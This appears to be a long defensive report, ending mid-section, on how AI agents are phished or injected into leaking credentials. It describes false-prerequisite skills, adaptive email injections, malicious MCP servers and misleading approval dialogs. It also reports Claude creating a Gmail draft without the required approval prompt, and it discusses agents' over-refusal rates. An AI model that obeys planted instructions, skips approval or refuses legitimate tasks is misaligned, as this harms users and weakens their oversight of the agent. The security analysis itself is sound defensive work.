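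Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their argument on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, whether it is appropriate to share information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and under what conditions it is shared. They apply the same test to an agent's actions. An attacker can always supply a false detail that would make the action appropriate if it were true. An agent that accepts such details can be deceived, but if it rejects them, it will also refuse people whose details are true.

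They present this as an informal argument, but they also tested it. They wrote pairs of work emails that differed in one clause, which either claimed that the user's assistant already had authority to reply or made a neutral request. Two widely used injection detectors could barely tell the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The test's design partly explains this result, because the detectors saw only the email and not what the user had authorised, but many real filters also see only the email.

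In another experiment, an automated attacker kept revising its false context until the email assistant complied. It succeeded 96.7% of the time against an assistant that had resisted more than 99% of fixed attacks. Training a model to resist injections didn't reliably help either. When the user had asked only for a summary, an ordinary Llama model sent an unauthorised reply to 54% of the emails claiming authority, while a version trained to resist injections replied to 88%. When asked to report suspicious emails, the trained version flagged 55% of planted instructions, compared with 90% for the original.

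The system cards and the impossibility argument are compatible. The cards report how often particular attacks succeed, and that rate can fall a long way without reaching zero. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian claim that it can't reach zero for every attack unless the agent also refuses legitimate requests. The 96.7% result also shows that a low success rate for fixed attacks is weak evidence of how often an attacker who adapts will succeed.

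Their argument applies especially well to skills. A browser agent has little reason to obey a web page, so developers can train it to ignore most instructions there, but a skill consists of instructions that the agent is supposed to follow. "This skill needs OpenClawCLI" contains no suspicious wording, and if it were true, installing the program would be reasonable. A model that ignored every prerequisite would be safe from this attack but unable to use many legitimate skills.

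The argument is weaker when the agent can check the claim, because it assumes the agent must decide using only the evidence the attacker provides. An agent could get other evidence by looking for OpenClawCLI in OpenClaw's official documentation, or by asking the head of department about the refund. Checking takes time, and some claims have no official source to check against, but a false prerequisite for well-known software is among the easier claims to expose.

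### The cost of caution

An agent can avoid almost every attack by doing very little. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off in October by giving agents the passwords and personal details of fictional users and showing them both phishing pages and legitimate sign-in pages for 15 invented services. The researchers recorded what each agent submitted instead of relying on the agent's description of what it did.

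In the first setting, the user gave the agent a link and asked it to sign in. In the second, the user asked it only to sort through an inbox containing either a phishing email or a genuine request from a service. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked information in 31.2% of phishing cases in the first setting and 1.8% in the second. Its false refusal rate rose from 6.6% to 88.3%.

| Model | Leaks when asked to sign in | False refusals when asked to sign in | Leaks when sorting an inbox | False refusals when sorting an inbox |
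|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |

Ahmed and colleagues count a "false refusal" whenever the agent doesn't submit a form on a legitimate page, even if it never refused anything, so the term sounds harsher than the behaviour it describes. A user who asked for a sorted inbox might be glad that the agent left the signing in to them. The 88.3% therefore shows that Opus 4.8 rarely signed in without being asked, which is a drawback only for users who wanted it to.

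Opus 4.8 was much better at spotting false web addresses than its overall leak rate suggests. When asked to sign in, it leaked credentials in 90.6% of cases where the address was correct but the connection was unencrypted, compared with 9.4% where the address contained a small misspelling. Unencrypted pages were one of eight equally common types of deception but accounted for more than a third of its leaks.

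Telling agents to be careful reduced leaks mainly by making them do less. When the user's sign-in request was cautiously worded, GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell by 50.5 percentage points, and its completion rate for legitimate tasks fell by 46.9. Giving agents the services' official addresses and telling them to check addresses against them worked better. With this method, GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell by 49.5 points and its completion rate for legitimate tasks rose by 23.4. Five of the seven models improved on both measures. This is consistent with the weak point in the impossibility argument, since the official address is evidence outside the attacker's control.

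Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether an agent that avoided a phishing link could still complete the user's task by finding the real site. The best model, GPT-5-mini, did so in 27.7% of cases. Opus 4.8 leaked nothing but never completed the task. If an agent rejects a false request and leaves the task unfinished, the user may well open the phishing email and try the link themselves.

*CredLeakBench* tests whether agents give secrets away, not whether they ask their users for them. The six earlier studies that Ahmed and colleagues compare it with also focus on agents that disclose data or take harmful actions themselves. No benchmark seems to measure how often agents relay an attacker's request for a password or an installation to their users. The nearest evidence is still Trend Micro's comparison of Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o.

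Such a benchmark would need both genuine and false requests, as would the missing experiment on users. For each request, it would record what the agent told the user, including whether the agent said where the request came from.

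## Keeping passwords and keys out of the conversation

Users have trouble spotting a false request for a password or key in the chat because genuine requests are so common. If a legitimate agent never needed to see these secrets, users could treat any request for one as a sign of attack. Several standards and products are designed to eliminate genuine requests, either by sending the user to a web page outside the chat or by letting a separate program hold the secret and use it on the agent's behalf.

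Most of the tools that agents connect to don't work this way yet. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that give agents access to tools and data. Of these, 88% need credentials and 53% rely on fixed API keys or access tokens, while only 8.5% use OAuth.

A key pasted into a chat is hard to take back. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) point out that the software may copy the key into the conversation history, logs, the agent's memory, generated code and error reports. Deleting the message removes only one of those copies, so the safe response is to replace the key.

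### How an MCP server asks for input

In MCP, elicitation lets a server ask the user for input. The request goes through the client, the part of the agent's software that talks to the server. For example, if the agent calls a tool to book a table, the server may need to know the number of guests. According to the 28 July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the server now ends the call by returning a list of what it needs, and the client repeats the call with the answers attached.

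*Elicitation* (2026), part of the official Model Context Protocol rules, gives servers two ways to request information from users. In form mode, the client displays a simple form and passes the answers to the server. Servers may use a form to ask for a name or an email address, but not for passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials. For secrets they must use URL mode, in which the client sends the user to a web page and never receives what the user enters there.

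Barbettini and Dawson (2025) proposed the second mode in *URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions* because servers had no standard way to collect a secret safely. They wrote that without one, developers would resort to workarounds such as asking for API keys in forms.

URL mode gives the client several duties:

| What the client does | Status | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
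| Shows which server is asking | Required | A request that seems to come from the agent itself |
| Shows the full address before the user agrees | Required | A link hidden behind a harmless label |
| Opens the page only after the user agrees, and loads nothing from it earlier | Required | Contact with a harmful site before the user has decided |
| Opens the page where neither the client nor the model can read it | Required | A password that leaks into the chat or its logs |
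| Highlights the domain and warns about suspicious addresses | Recommended | Look-alike sites |
| Leaves links in other parts of the request unclickable | Recommended | Links that bypass the checks above |

On an iPhone, for instance, the client should open the page in a browser view that the surrounding app can't read. A suspicious address might contain Punycode, an encoding for non-Latin letters that can make a Cyrillic "а" pass for a Latin one.

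When the user clicks "accept", they agree only to open the page. The client gets no direct report of what happens there. An earlier version of MCP let the server send a notice when the user had finished, but the change list from Model Context Protocol (2026) removes that notice. The client now gets the outcome by repeating the original call. If the page is harmful, the client therefore can't detect whether the user typed a password there.

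The server has to check that the person who signs in to connect an outside account is the person who requested the connection. The Model Context Protocol specification explains why with two users of the same honest server, Alice and Bob. Alice starts connecting an outside account, receives a link and tricks Bob into opening it. Bob signs in to his own account, thinking that he is setting up his own connection. If the server doesn't check who made the request, it links Bob's account to Alice's profile, and Alice can use his account.

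To prevent this, the link can lead to a page on the server's own site, which checks whether the user signed in to that browser is the one who made the request. The page sends the user on to the outside service only if the two match. The server then stores the resulting credentials and must never pass them to the client.

### A server that breaks the rules

The ban on asking for passwords in a form applies to servers, and a criminal who runs a server will ignore it. The specification doesn't require clients to reject such a form. It also doesn't prescribe how the request should look on screen.

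Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When MCP Servers Attack*, describe how a restaurant-booking tool could use elicitation to announce a free-meal lottery and ask for the user's government ID number. They also built a malicious server that offered users a ready-made prompt with unnecessary fields for sensitive information. The desktop version of Claude displayed the prompt's input form, but they didn't test whether people would fill it in.

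Criminals can also skip elicitation and put the request in a tool's ordinary output. Zhao and colleagues tested a server with malicious tool output 15 times on each of ten combinations of agent software and model. The attack worked every time, and they report that all the models relayed the malicious content to users. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may resist the attack better.

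Honest developers also break the rules. The official Python toolkit for servers, described in Model Context Protocol's *elicitation*, checks that each form field has a permitted type, such as text or a number. It advises developers to use URL mode for credentials but doesn't enforce this, so a text field labelled "API key" would pass. According to the same page, some clients may let an agent answer a form without asking its user. An agent with a key in its memory could then give it away without the user seeing any request.

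Researchers have found other rules that implementers leave out. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) reports that the Python toolkit omitted a rule about announcing changes to a server's tools, so a malicious server could rewrite the tools' descriptions without any alert. *MCPGuard* (2026) tested 32 public servers, including some from Google and Microsoft, and all accepted two kinds of malformed data during connection. Neither result concerns elicitation, but both make it risky to assume that software that claims to support the specification follows it.

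An outsider may even be able to phish users through an honest server. Belt showed in *MCP Phantom Task Injection* that an attacker could make a carelessly built server send its own user a request for credentials. Anthropic replied that the attack depends on a server that already violates the specification, and Belt accepts this. The July release removed the session identifier that the attack relied on, though older servers still use it.

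### What clients can enforce

A client can refuse to display a form with a field labelled "password", "key" or "recovery phrase". It can also check the user's answer before sending it. Many API keys start with a recognisable series of characters, and Kenney and colleagues recommend detecting such patterns in chat messages and offering the user a connection button instead. But ordinary passwords have no fixed pattern, and an attacker can avoid the label check by calling the field "setup phrase". These checks would catch most developers who ask for credentials out of carelessness, but only some of the criminals.

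The client has full control over links. Barbettini and Dawson barred links from forms partly so that a client could refuse to make any link in a form clickable. A genuine link then always comes with the full address and a consent step. Since the recommended setup starts on the server's own site, a client could also warn the user when the link leads to another site. But a criminal who runs both the server and a fake sign-in page can put them on the same domain, and then the warning won't appear.

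Naming the server helps only if the name is reliable. *MCP-38* (2026) describes an attacker who registers a server as "github-mcp-server" so that it appears in search results beside legitimate ones. A valid security certificate doesn't prove that a server is legitimate, because it shows only that the client reached the address it requested. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) notes that MCP has no step in which the client decides whether a server may provide tools, and proposes adding one. A company could then limit its employees' agents to servers it has checked, though the list of approved servers would need the same kind of screening as a skill registry.

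Vercel's *Form mode vs URL mode in MCP elicitation* acknowledges that look-alike domains remain a phishing risk and argues that URL mode is still worthwhile because it keeps the credential out of the client and the model. This protects the credential from leaking through logs, but no client can make a malicious page safe, so URL mode doesn't help someone who has typed a password into one.

URL mode may also give users a bad habit. People have been taught for years not to follow a link in a message and enter a password, but URL mode is designed for users to follow a link from their assistant and enter a key. If users did this every few weeks, the "Verify your Identity" link in Permiso's false Copilot alert would look more normal to them. Nobody seems to have tested whether URL mode has this effect. It does at least give attentive users a domain name to check, which a request in the chat doesn't.

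Support for URL mode is uneven as well. Vercel compared ten clients and developer toolkits in August 2026 and found that eight supported forms and three clearly supported URL mode. A fourth, Claude Code, documented URL mode but had an open report of it failing. Claude's website and Google's Gemini CLI supported neither mode.

Developers whose users have a client that supports only forms will be tempted to ask for the key in a form anyway. When honest developers do this, such a request becomes a weaker sign of an attack. Agent Client Protocol, a related standard for connecting agents to applications such as code editors, requires the agent to find another safe method or let the operation fail if the client can't open a web page safely. It also adds private keys and recovery codes to the list of forbidden secrets.

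### Credential vaults

A credential vault is a separate component that stores secrets, such as keys. The agent specifies a connection, such as "GitHub", and an action. The vault adds the key to the outgoing request, and the agent receives only the result. Because the agent never has the key, an attacker who takes over the agent can't make it reveal the key.

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested such a vault made by their employer, Corvic AI. They ran code in the closed-off environment that the company's agents use and allowed the code one connection at a time, to either GitHub or FRED, a source of economic data.

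The researchers first had to show that the vault worked, because code with no internet access would also leak nothing. The code requested the signed-in user's details from GitHub without supplying a credential, and GitHub returned them, so the vault must have added the key.

They then looked for the key in places where an attacker might find it:

- None of the 20 environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, contained a secret, and none of 12 common locations for credential files existed.
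- Three websites that send back whatever they receive returned no key. OpenAI's interface, contacted while the GitHub connection was active, replied that no credential had arrived.
- The code could not reach the internal addresses from which cloud computers can obtain credentials of their own.

All 16 checks gave the result the researchers had specified in advance, but the FRED connection didn't work. FRED requires the key in the web address, and the vault had put it in a header, a separate part of the request. Nothing leaked, but a user whose connection fails for no visible reason might well paste the key into the chat to finish the task.

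Sixteen checks of one product by its maker are a sensible functional test but a weak security test. Kenney and colleagues didn't examine what happens when an approved site redirects to another one, or when criminals have taken over an approved site. They also didn't attack an agent with planted instructions, though they call trying such an attack the most valuable next step.

Researchers used their own judgement, not measurements, to rate eight threats before and after adding a vault. They multiplied likelihood by impact, for a maximum score of 25. The risk score for a secret pasted into a prompt falls from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many permissions falls only from 20 to 15. A hijacked agent that can't read the GitHub key can still use the connection to delete a project if the key allows it.

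The 4 for pasted secrets looks optimistic for phishing. A vault removes the legitimate reason to paste a key, but a user who doesn't know that the agent doesn't need the key can still be tricked into pasting it.

Another limit is that, as Ganesan notes, most secrets in vaults are still bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. Tokens that expire quickly reduce the damage from a theft, but *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, lists more frequent sign-ins among the drawbacks. Frequent genuine requests to sign in again also make a fake one harder to spot.

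### Password managers and taking over the browser

An agent that browses the web runs into login pages. Until recently, users had to either give the agent their password or take over and log in themselves, according to The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords*.

An agent can pause at the login page, let the user sign in by hand, and then continue. OpenAI's browsing agent Operator, released in January 2025, did this, and OpenAI said that Operator took no screenshots while the user was in control. This keeps the password out of the conversation, but the user still types it into a page that the agent chose. If a planted instruction or a bad search result has led the agent to a fake login page, the user arrives there without having seen the link. The user may also lose the protection of a password manager, which normally offers a saved password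 only on the site it belongs to. The password manager may not work in a browser that runs on the assistant maker's computers, in which case the user has to type or paste the password.

Some password managers can now fill in logins for AI assistants. *How AI agents can log in without seeing your passwords* reports that two have such a feature, and that 1Password's integration with Claude launched in July 2026. When Claude reaches a login page, it requests the credential from 1Password instead of asking the user to type it, as Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* explains. 1Password shows the user which saved login Claude has requested, and the user can approve it with a fingerprint. Claude stops reading the page while 1Password fills it in, and resumes after the browser has submitted the password.

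The pause matters because ordinary autofill puts the password on a page that the agent can read. *Mind the Web* (2025) demonstrated this on Do Browser, an agent that runs as a browser extension, by extracting a Facebook login that the browser had filled in. 1Password also limits each approval to the logins the user selected and to one agent session, and the permission ends with that session.

For people who use this feature, a chat message asking for a website password is plainly suspicious, since the agent has another way to get it. So far that group is small, because the integration is in beta for paying Claude users on Macs, it needs Claude's browser extension, and companies have to switch it on. The published descriptions come from the firms that built it. Once the agent has signed in, it can do whatever the account allows, so an attacker who plants an instruction can still misuse the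 account without learning the password.

### Passkeys

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of mathematically linked keys. When a user creates a passkey, their device or password manager keeps the private key and gives the website the public one. To sign in:

1. The website sends a random number that it uses only once.
2. The browser adds the address of the site it is connected to.
3. The user confirms with a fingerprint, a face scan or the device's PIN.
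4. The device signs the number and the address with the private key for that site.
5. The website checks the signature with the public key.

Ganesan stresses that the browser, not the user, supplies the address. On a fake site with one letter changed, the browser finds no passkey for that address and has nothing to sign with. Even a user who fully trusts the page can't give the secret away, as they could with a password or a code from a phone. This also defeats reverse-proxy attacks, because the signature that the fake page relays would contain the wrong address.

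In URL mode, passkeys are the best defense against look-alike domains. If the account accepts only passkeys, following a false link to a copy of its sign-in page does the user little harm. Many accounts keep a password as a fallback, though, so an attacker can use the fake page to claim that passkeys are unavailable and ask for the password instead.

Passkeys do much less against the OpenClaw attacks. The malware showed a box asking for the Mac's login password, so there was no website address for the browser to check. Atomic Stealer also copied session cookies, which work just as well for an attacker if the user signed in with a passkey. Passkeys also do much less against OAuth consent phishing such as CoPhish, because the victim signs in on Microsoft's real page.

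Agents can't use passkeys by themselves, since a person has to confirm each sign-in. Ganesan proposes an equivalent for them. The software around the model, rather than the model itself, would supply the address of each connection, and a separate program would sign requests with keys that can't leave the computer's secure hardware. The user would set the agent's limits with their own passkey and approve risky actions one by one. Services would issue only tokens that don't work without the agent's key, so a thief couldn't use a copied token elsewhere. Ganesan hasn't yet built a full version. Malware on the same computer could still request signatures from the signing program, which would have to detect that the requests didn't come from the agent.

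### One mail account, connected three ways

Suppose a user wants an agent to summarise their mail every morning.

In the simplest design, the agent asks for an app password, a long password that a mail provider generates for a single program. The user creates one and pastes it into the chat, which puts it in the conversation history and in the text the model processes. The agent probably also saves it in a settings file so that it can check the mail later, and malware can read such files. Ganesan describes a 2025 attack on developers in which malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 computers.

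In the second design, the mail tool's MCP server asks for the app password in a form, which breaks the rules. The password passes through the client and anything between the client and the server, even though it doesn't appear as a chat message. AWS, for example, documents a gateway that forwards users' form answers to the server. According to Vercel, form answers also pass through the model's context. The server then stores the password, and the user has to trust whoever runs the server.

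In the third design, the user clicks "Connect mail". The client shows the address of the vault's website and opens it in a browser after the user agrees. The vault checks that this is the same user who clicked and sends them to the mail provider, where they sign in with a passkey and allow the application to read mail but not send it. The provider gives the vault a refresh token, which the vault stores and exchanges for short-lived access tokens. Each morning the agent asks for new messages, the vault attaches an access token to the request, and the model receives only the messages. Some vaults give the agent's tools a token. In the calendar example in Auth0's *Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks and How to Fix Them*, the tool receives a token limited to calendar events when it runs, but it never receives the user's password.

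| | Key in the chat | Form | OAuth through a vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user enters, and where | An app password, in the chat | An app password, in the client's form | A passkey confirmation, for the provider's own page |
| Where the secret is stored | Chat history, the agent's settings, perhaps logs and memory | The MCP server, perhaps logs along the way | A refresh token in the vault |
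| What the model can see | The app password | Possibly the app password | The messages |
| What a thief could do with the stored secret | Usually read and send mail until the user cancels the password | The same | Read mail until the user or provider withdraws access |
| How a false request for the app password would look | Exactly like the original setup | Much like the original setup | Unlike anything in the original setup |

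Suppose an email with hidden text makes the agent announce that the mail connection has expired and ask for a new app password. Under the first design, the user has answered the same question before and will probably answer it again. Under the third, they have never had an app password for this agent and would have to create one, which gives them time to wonder why. A careful attacker would ask them to "reconnect" instead and supply a link. The passkey won't work if the link leads to a copy of the mail provider's page, but it will work if the link leads to the provider's real page and asks the user to approve the attacker's application. In that case, the user's only warning is the name and permissions on the consent screen.

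Attackers can also use hidden text to target the agent without asking the user for anything, for example by instructing it to forward last month's invoices to a stranger. Under the third design, the provider would block the email because the user never gave the agent permission to send mail. An app password usually allows sending.

None of the three designs protects a user who installs a fake tool and types their Mac password into the malware's prompt. A vault on another company's servers keeps the refresh token out of the malware's reach, but the user signed in to the mail provider in their own browser, and the malware can still copy the session cookie from there. Changing the Mac password wouldn't invalidate that cookie, so the user would have to sign out of every session at the provider.

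## Showing users who is asking and what they approve

A user looking at a password box usually can't tell which program displayed it. Any program that can open a window can show a copy of a system dialog in it. An essay quoted in Schneier on Security's *Impersonating iOS Password Prompts* explains that on iPhones, a standard pop-up that Apple provides to app developers can look exactly like Apple's own request for an Apple ID password. The genuine request also appears inside other companies' apps, so users have no reason to be surprised by it there. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested imitation password boxes that needed only ordinary web page code, not an app.

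These systems lack a trusted path, a channel between user and system whose prompts other software can't imitate or answer. Malware that can imitate these prompts may get the user to type a password into the wrong program, and malware that can answer them can click "Allow" without the user. Operating systems are better at stopping malware from answering prompts than from imitating them.

### The secure attention key and the secure desktop

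Windows doesn't let other programs intercept Ctrl+Alt+Del, so a user who presses it knows that the next screen comes from Windows. Such a key combination is called a secure attention key. Microsoft's *Interactive logon* explains that an organisation might require it at every sign-in because malware could otherwise display a copy of the sign-in box and record the password.

The key doesn't help a user who fails to notice that the step is missing. Malware can display a password box that doesn't mention Ctrl+Alt+Del, and many people would type their password into it. This is probably why experts have a low opinion of a Windows policy that also requires the key for other credential requests. Raymond Chen (2019) writes in *Asking for clear written documentation* that Microsoft never recommended the policy in its published security settings, and he links to a talk in which the security specialist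 Aaron Margosis demonstrates how useless it is. A reader replied that the policy's description in Windows recommends turning it on.

The secure desktop protects prompts that appear without the user pressing anything, such as an installer's request for administrator rights. Windows dims the screen and switches to a separate desktop that contains only the prompt. According to Microsoft's *User Account Control*, only trusted system processes can run there. Malware with the user's ordinary rights therefore can't cover the prompt, read what the user types or press a button.

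Microsoft's *How User Account Control works* says that malware can still display a copy of the secure desktop, and that the harm depends on what the prompt requires. By default, an administrator only clicks "Yes" or "No", and clicking "Yes" on a copy gives the malware nothing, because Windows never receives the click. A standard user has to enter an administrator's password, which a copy can collect. Microsoft nevertheless recommends standard accounts as more secure. They limit what malware can do by itself, but they also give people more practice typing passwords into prompts.

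Microsoft adds that a stolen password doesn't by itself give malware administrator rights, and that the imitation can appear only if the user has already installed malware. In the OpenClaw attacks, however, the user has just installed malware, so the second point is little reassurance. An imitation can also come from a web page, as did the one that fooled the most people in Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' experiment. It copied the permission box but didn't dim the screen, because dimming only the page would have looked suspicious. Many users evidently didn't treat the missing dimming as a warning. At the time, Windows displayed some genuine password boxes without dimming the screen, such as when users had to sign in again to Microsoft's mail program, Outlook.

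### Recognising a genuine Mac dialog

macOS displays its password dialogs on the ordinary desktop, so users have to judge them mainly by appearance. The Eclectic Light Company's *How to tell genuine password requests from fakes* (2024) lists what to look for when a program wants administrator rights. The dialog should have a padlock with a small icon of the requesting program, the program's name in bold, a stated purpose, the user's name already filled in and a Cancel button.

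The checklist exposes careless fakes, including the dialog in the Claude Code case that had no way to cancel, but not careful ones. In July 2026 the security company Group-IB described ClickLock, a Mac infostealer whose password box shows the user's real name and a downloaded Apple icon.

Few people seem to apply such a checklist. In Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' experiment, 20% of participants gave their real password when the cancel button was missing or disabled, compared with 18% when it worked, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

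The Eclectic Light Company says a fingerprint request is a much better sign that a dialog is genuine, because such a request is harder to fake. Users who respond with a fingerprint also don't type a password that malware could steal. But not every Mac has a fingerprint reader, and macOS asks for the password if the fingerprint fails, so users can't assume that every password box is an attack.

### Warnings about commands pasted into Terminal

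macOS now warns about some commands before they run. Apple introduced the warning with macOS 26.4 in March 2026, as MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* (2026) reports. The alert's heading is "Possible malware, Paste blocked", and its text lists chat agents among the sources of harmful commands. Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* tells users to click "Paste Anyway" only if they are certain that they trust the source.

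This alert is one of three protections described in Apple's *Terminal and script protections*:

| Protection | What triggers it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Paste warning | An infrequent Terminal user pastes text from a browser, mail or messaging app | Developers, and commands that an agent runs itself |
| Command blocking | A command pasted into any terminal application contacts a known malicious site or behaves like known malware | New sites and new malware |
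| Script scanning | A script in AppleScript, the Mac's automation language, or its JavaScript equivalent matches known malware | New or altered scripts |

The paste warning appears whatever the command contains, but only if the user hasn't opened Terminal for more than 30 days and the Mac has no common developer tools. It also doesn't appear in the first 24 hours after someone sets up a new Mac. These exceptions spare experienced users a warning they would soon ignore. But they also mean that most people who use coding agents don't see it, though their computers often hold valuable keys. Someone who installs an agent on the day they set up a new Mac may not see it either.

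It isn't clear whether the warning covers text copied from an agent's own desktop application. Apple's alert mentions chat agents, but its security guide lists browsers, mail and messaging programs, and Preview, the Mac's document viewer. A user who reads the agent's answer in a browser should get the warning if they meet the other conditions.

Script scanning could stop the fake password box, because ClickLock displays it with the Mac's AppleScript tool. But the scanner would have to recognise the script, and no antivirus engine on VirusTotal detected ClickLock's first script when Group-IB analysed it.

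Apple's protections have stopped at least one real attack. *ClickFix-Angriff über Reddit* (Chris, 2026), a report on the German Apple news site ifun.de, describes a fake HBO Max advertisement that led Mac users to a malicious command, which macOS blocked. No figures exist for how many such commands macOS fails to block.

### What you approve is what executes

An agent's approval dialog can be genuine and still mislead the user, because an attacker who controls the agent also controls how it describes the action. The security company Checkmarx calls this attack Lies-in-the-Loop, and Weng lists several versions of it. The agent may describe a harmful command as harmless, or add so much text that the harmful part scrolls out of view. The command may be encoded, so that the user cannot understand it even when the dialog shows it exactly. The attacker can also swap in a different command after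 the user approves the first.

Weng's proposed remedy, Consent Integrity, comes from the digital signature principle "what you see is what you sign". A signature applies to a file's underlying data, and a compromised program can display that data misleadingly, so a person can sign one thing while looking at another. Hardware wallets for cryptocurrency address this with their own small screen. Malware on the computer may show the right recipient while preparing a payment to the wrong one, but the wallet's screen shows the recipient in the payment the user is about to sign.

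Consent Integrity has four conditions:

1. A trusted component outside the agent describes the real action, without relying on the agent's account of it.
2. The description includes the facts that matter for security, such as which servers the action contacts and whether it runs downloaded code, reads credentials or permanently deletes anything.
3. The agent can't imitate the prompt, cover it or answer it.
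4. Only the action that the user approved can run.

The third condition is a trusted path. The second condition is harder to meet for an agent than for a wallet, because a payment has a recipient and an amount, while an agent's action may be a compiled program whose effects are hard to predict. Weng therefore also defines a more realistic goal, in which the trusted component labels anything it can't interpret as uninspectable and never presents it as safe.

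In Weng's example, a compromised agent describes a command as "Apply the recommended editor settings". The prototype decodes the command, warns that it will run code from the internet, and names the server.

### A prototype that prompts for almost everything

Weng built the component that analyses and describes commands, and a check that ties each approval to one exact command. The design also depends on two things Weng only assumed: that all of the agent's actions pass through the trusted component, since the agent could otherwise bypass it, and that the trusted path exists. Weng used a stand-in for a compromised agent, not a commercial product.

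Weng tested the prototype on 1,330 harmful commands from GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs. The prototype let 133 of them (10.0%) pass silently, all of which used programs on its list of trusted tools. Of these, 85 wrote to temporary folders, which may do little harm by itself, but 21 were real abuses, such as escaping from a text editor to run other commands.

For ordinary use, Weng took 28,798 example commands from tldr, a community guide to command-line tools. The prototype marked 87.0% of them uninspectable, nearly always because the tool wasn't on the trusted list. The remaining shares in this table follow from Weng's counts:

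| Prototype's response | Harmful commands | Ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and names a specific danger | 30.5% | About 9% |
| Prompts and marks the command uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| Lets the command pass silently | 10.0% | 4.1% |

The prototype prompts the user slightly more often for ordinary commands than for harmful ones, so a prompt by itself is no reason for suspicion. A named danger is a better sign of harm, since it is over three times as common among harmful commands as among ordinary ones. But if the prototype prompted only when it named a danger, it would miss about 70% of the harmful commands.

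The 87.0% probably overstates how often a real user would see that label. The guide covers 6,503 tools, and its examples for an obscure tool count as much as those for one that a developer uses every hour. A list tailored to the user could let far more ordinary work through. Weng points out that a longer list would also let more abuse through, because attackers can misuse trusted tools. A shorter list would let through less abuse but also less ordinary work.

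Weng also ran the prototype on 22 harmful commands and scripts written or chosen for the study, and it caught them all. Weng puts little weight on that result because an earlier version had also scored perfectly on its own test set while missing common abuses.

Nobody has tested whether users understand the prototype's descriptions. The warning that a command "runs code from the internet" would apply to both the fake OpenClawCLI installer and many legitimate installers. To spot the fake, a user would need to recognise that the server has nothing to do with OpenClaw, which is much easier for a developer than for someone who only wants their mail summarised.

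### How commercial agents ask for permission

Today's agents are very different from Weng's design. In a July 2026 study, Michael and Roesner examined the ordinary chat versions of Claude and ChatGPT, ChatGPT's browser-controlling agent mode, and two desktop agents, Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex. They set up each product in a clean environment with a new account. Where a product allowed it, they granted access to a test Gmail account or a local folder and assigned tasks such as drafting and sending an email. They repeated the tasks under each permission setting, then revoked the access and checked whether it had ended.

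The products tended either to ask users for approval very often or to let a language model decide. ChatGPT's chat mode asked each time an action needed permission, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. Codex also asked users by default, but they could turn on automatic review by a model. That setting applied to every tool in the session, so a user couldn't let the model review file edits while personally approving every outgoing email.

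Claude's chat version sometimes skipped the approval prompt without telling the user. With Gmail drafts set to "Needs approval", it created a draft without asking, and the browser's log recorded the action as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool.

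A user who has chosen "Needs approval" will reasonably assume that if no prompt appears, the agent has done nothing that needs approval. That assumption was false here, although creating a draft that the user requested is hardly dangerous.

Claude Cowork also offered no way to revoke access to a folder, and an old session still had access when the researchers reopened it. As far as they could tell, the only ways to remove access permanently were to use the operating system's own controls, where available, or to uninstall the application.

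None of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner surveyed offers a complete alternative. About half reduce the work of setting permissions, about half define their rules formally, and about half enforce them without leaving the decision to a language model. None does all three, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

The study is a snapshot of products that change quickly and whose internal workings the researchers couldn't inspect. It tested when the agents ask and how users control them, but not whether an attacker could make an approval dialog misdescribe an action.

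### Where these defences meet the fake password box

In the OpenClaw attack, a truthful prompt would be most useful when the agent is about to install the fake tool. A component that met Weng's conditions would decode the installation command and show the user the address the command really contacts, along with a warning about downloaded code. This information would contradict the agent's claim that an OpenClaw component is missing.

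This works only if the agent runs the command. If the agent persuades the user to paste it into Terminal, the trusted component never handles it, and only Apple's checks might stop it. A designer could require agents to run all installations themselves, with a truthful prompt, and never give users commands to paste, so that a request to paste one would be a warning sign.

Once the malware is running, a better approval dialog for the agent can't help, and neither can naming the server in an MCP elicitation request, because the agent has nothing to do with the password box. The user needs a password dialog that the malware can't imitate, or a system that never requires them to type the password.

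The ClickLock malware shows that even a genuine dialog may not protect users. It first displays a fake password box. If the user cancels, it sets itself to restart at the next login. It then closes the user's applications about five times a second for up to 83 hours, so they can use only the password box. Group-IB found that another part of the malware does the same while a real macOS dialog asks the user to allow access to the key that protects Chrome's saved passwords. It also repeatedly closes the Mac's notification system for about six hours to block security warnings.

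That second dialog is a real macOS request, which the malware neither imitates nor answers. The user approves it because they can't use the computer otherwise. The Eclectic Light Company's advice to click Cancel when in doubt works only if cancelling stops the requests. Users facing ClickLock need to be able to reach the operating system, without malware blocking them, and stop the program making the request. Group-IB counted at least 100 victims in 33 countries but didn't report how many gave in to the pressure.

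### More prompts and less attention

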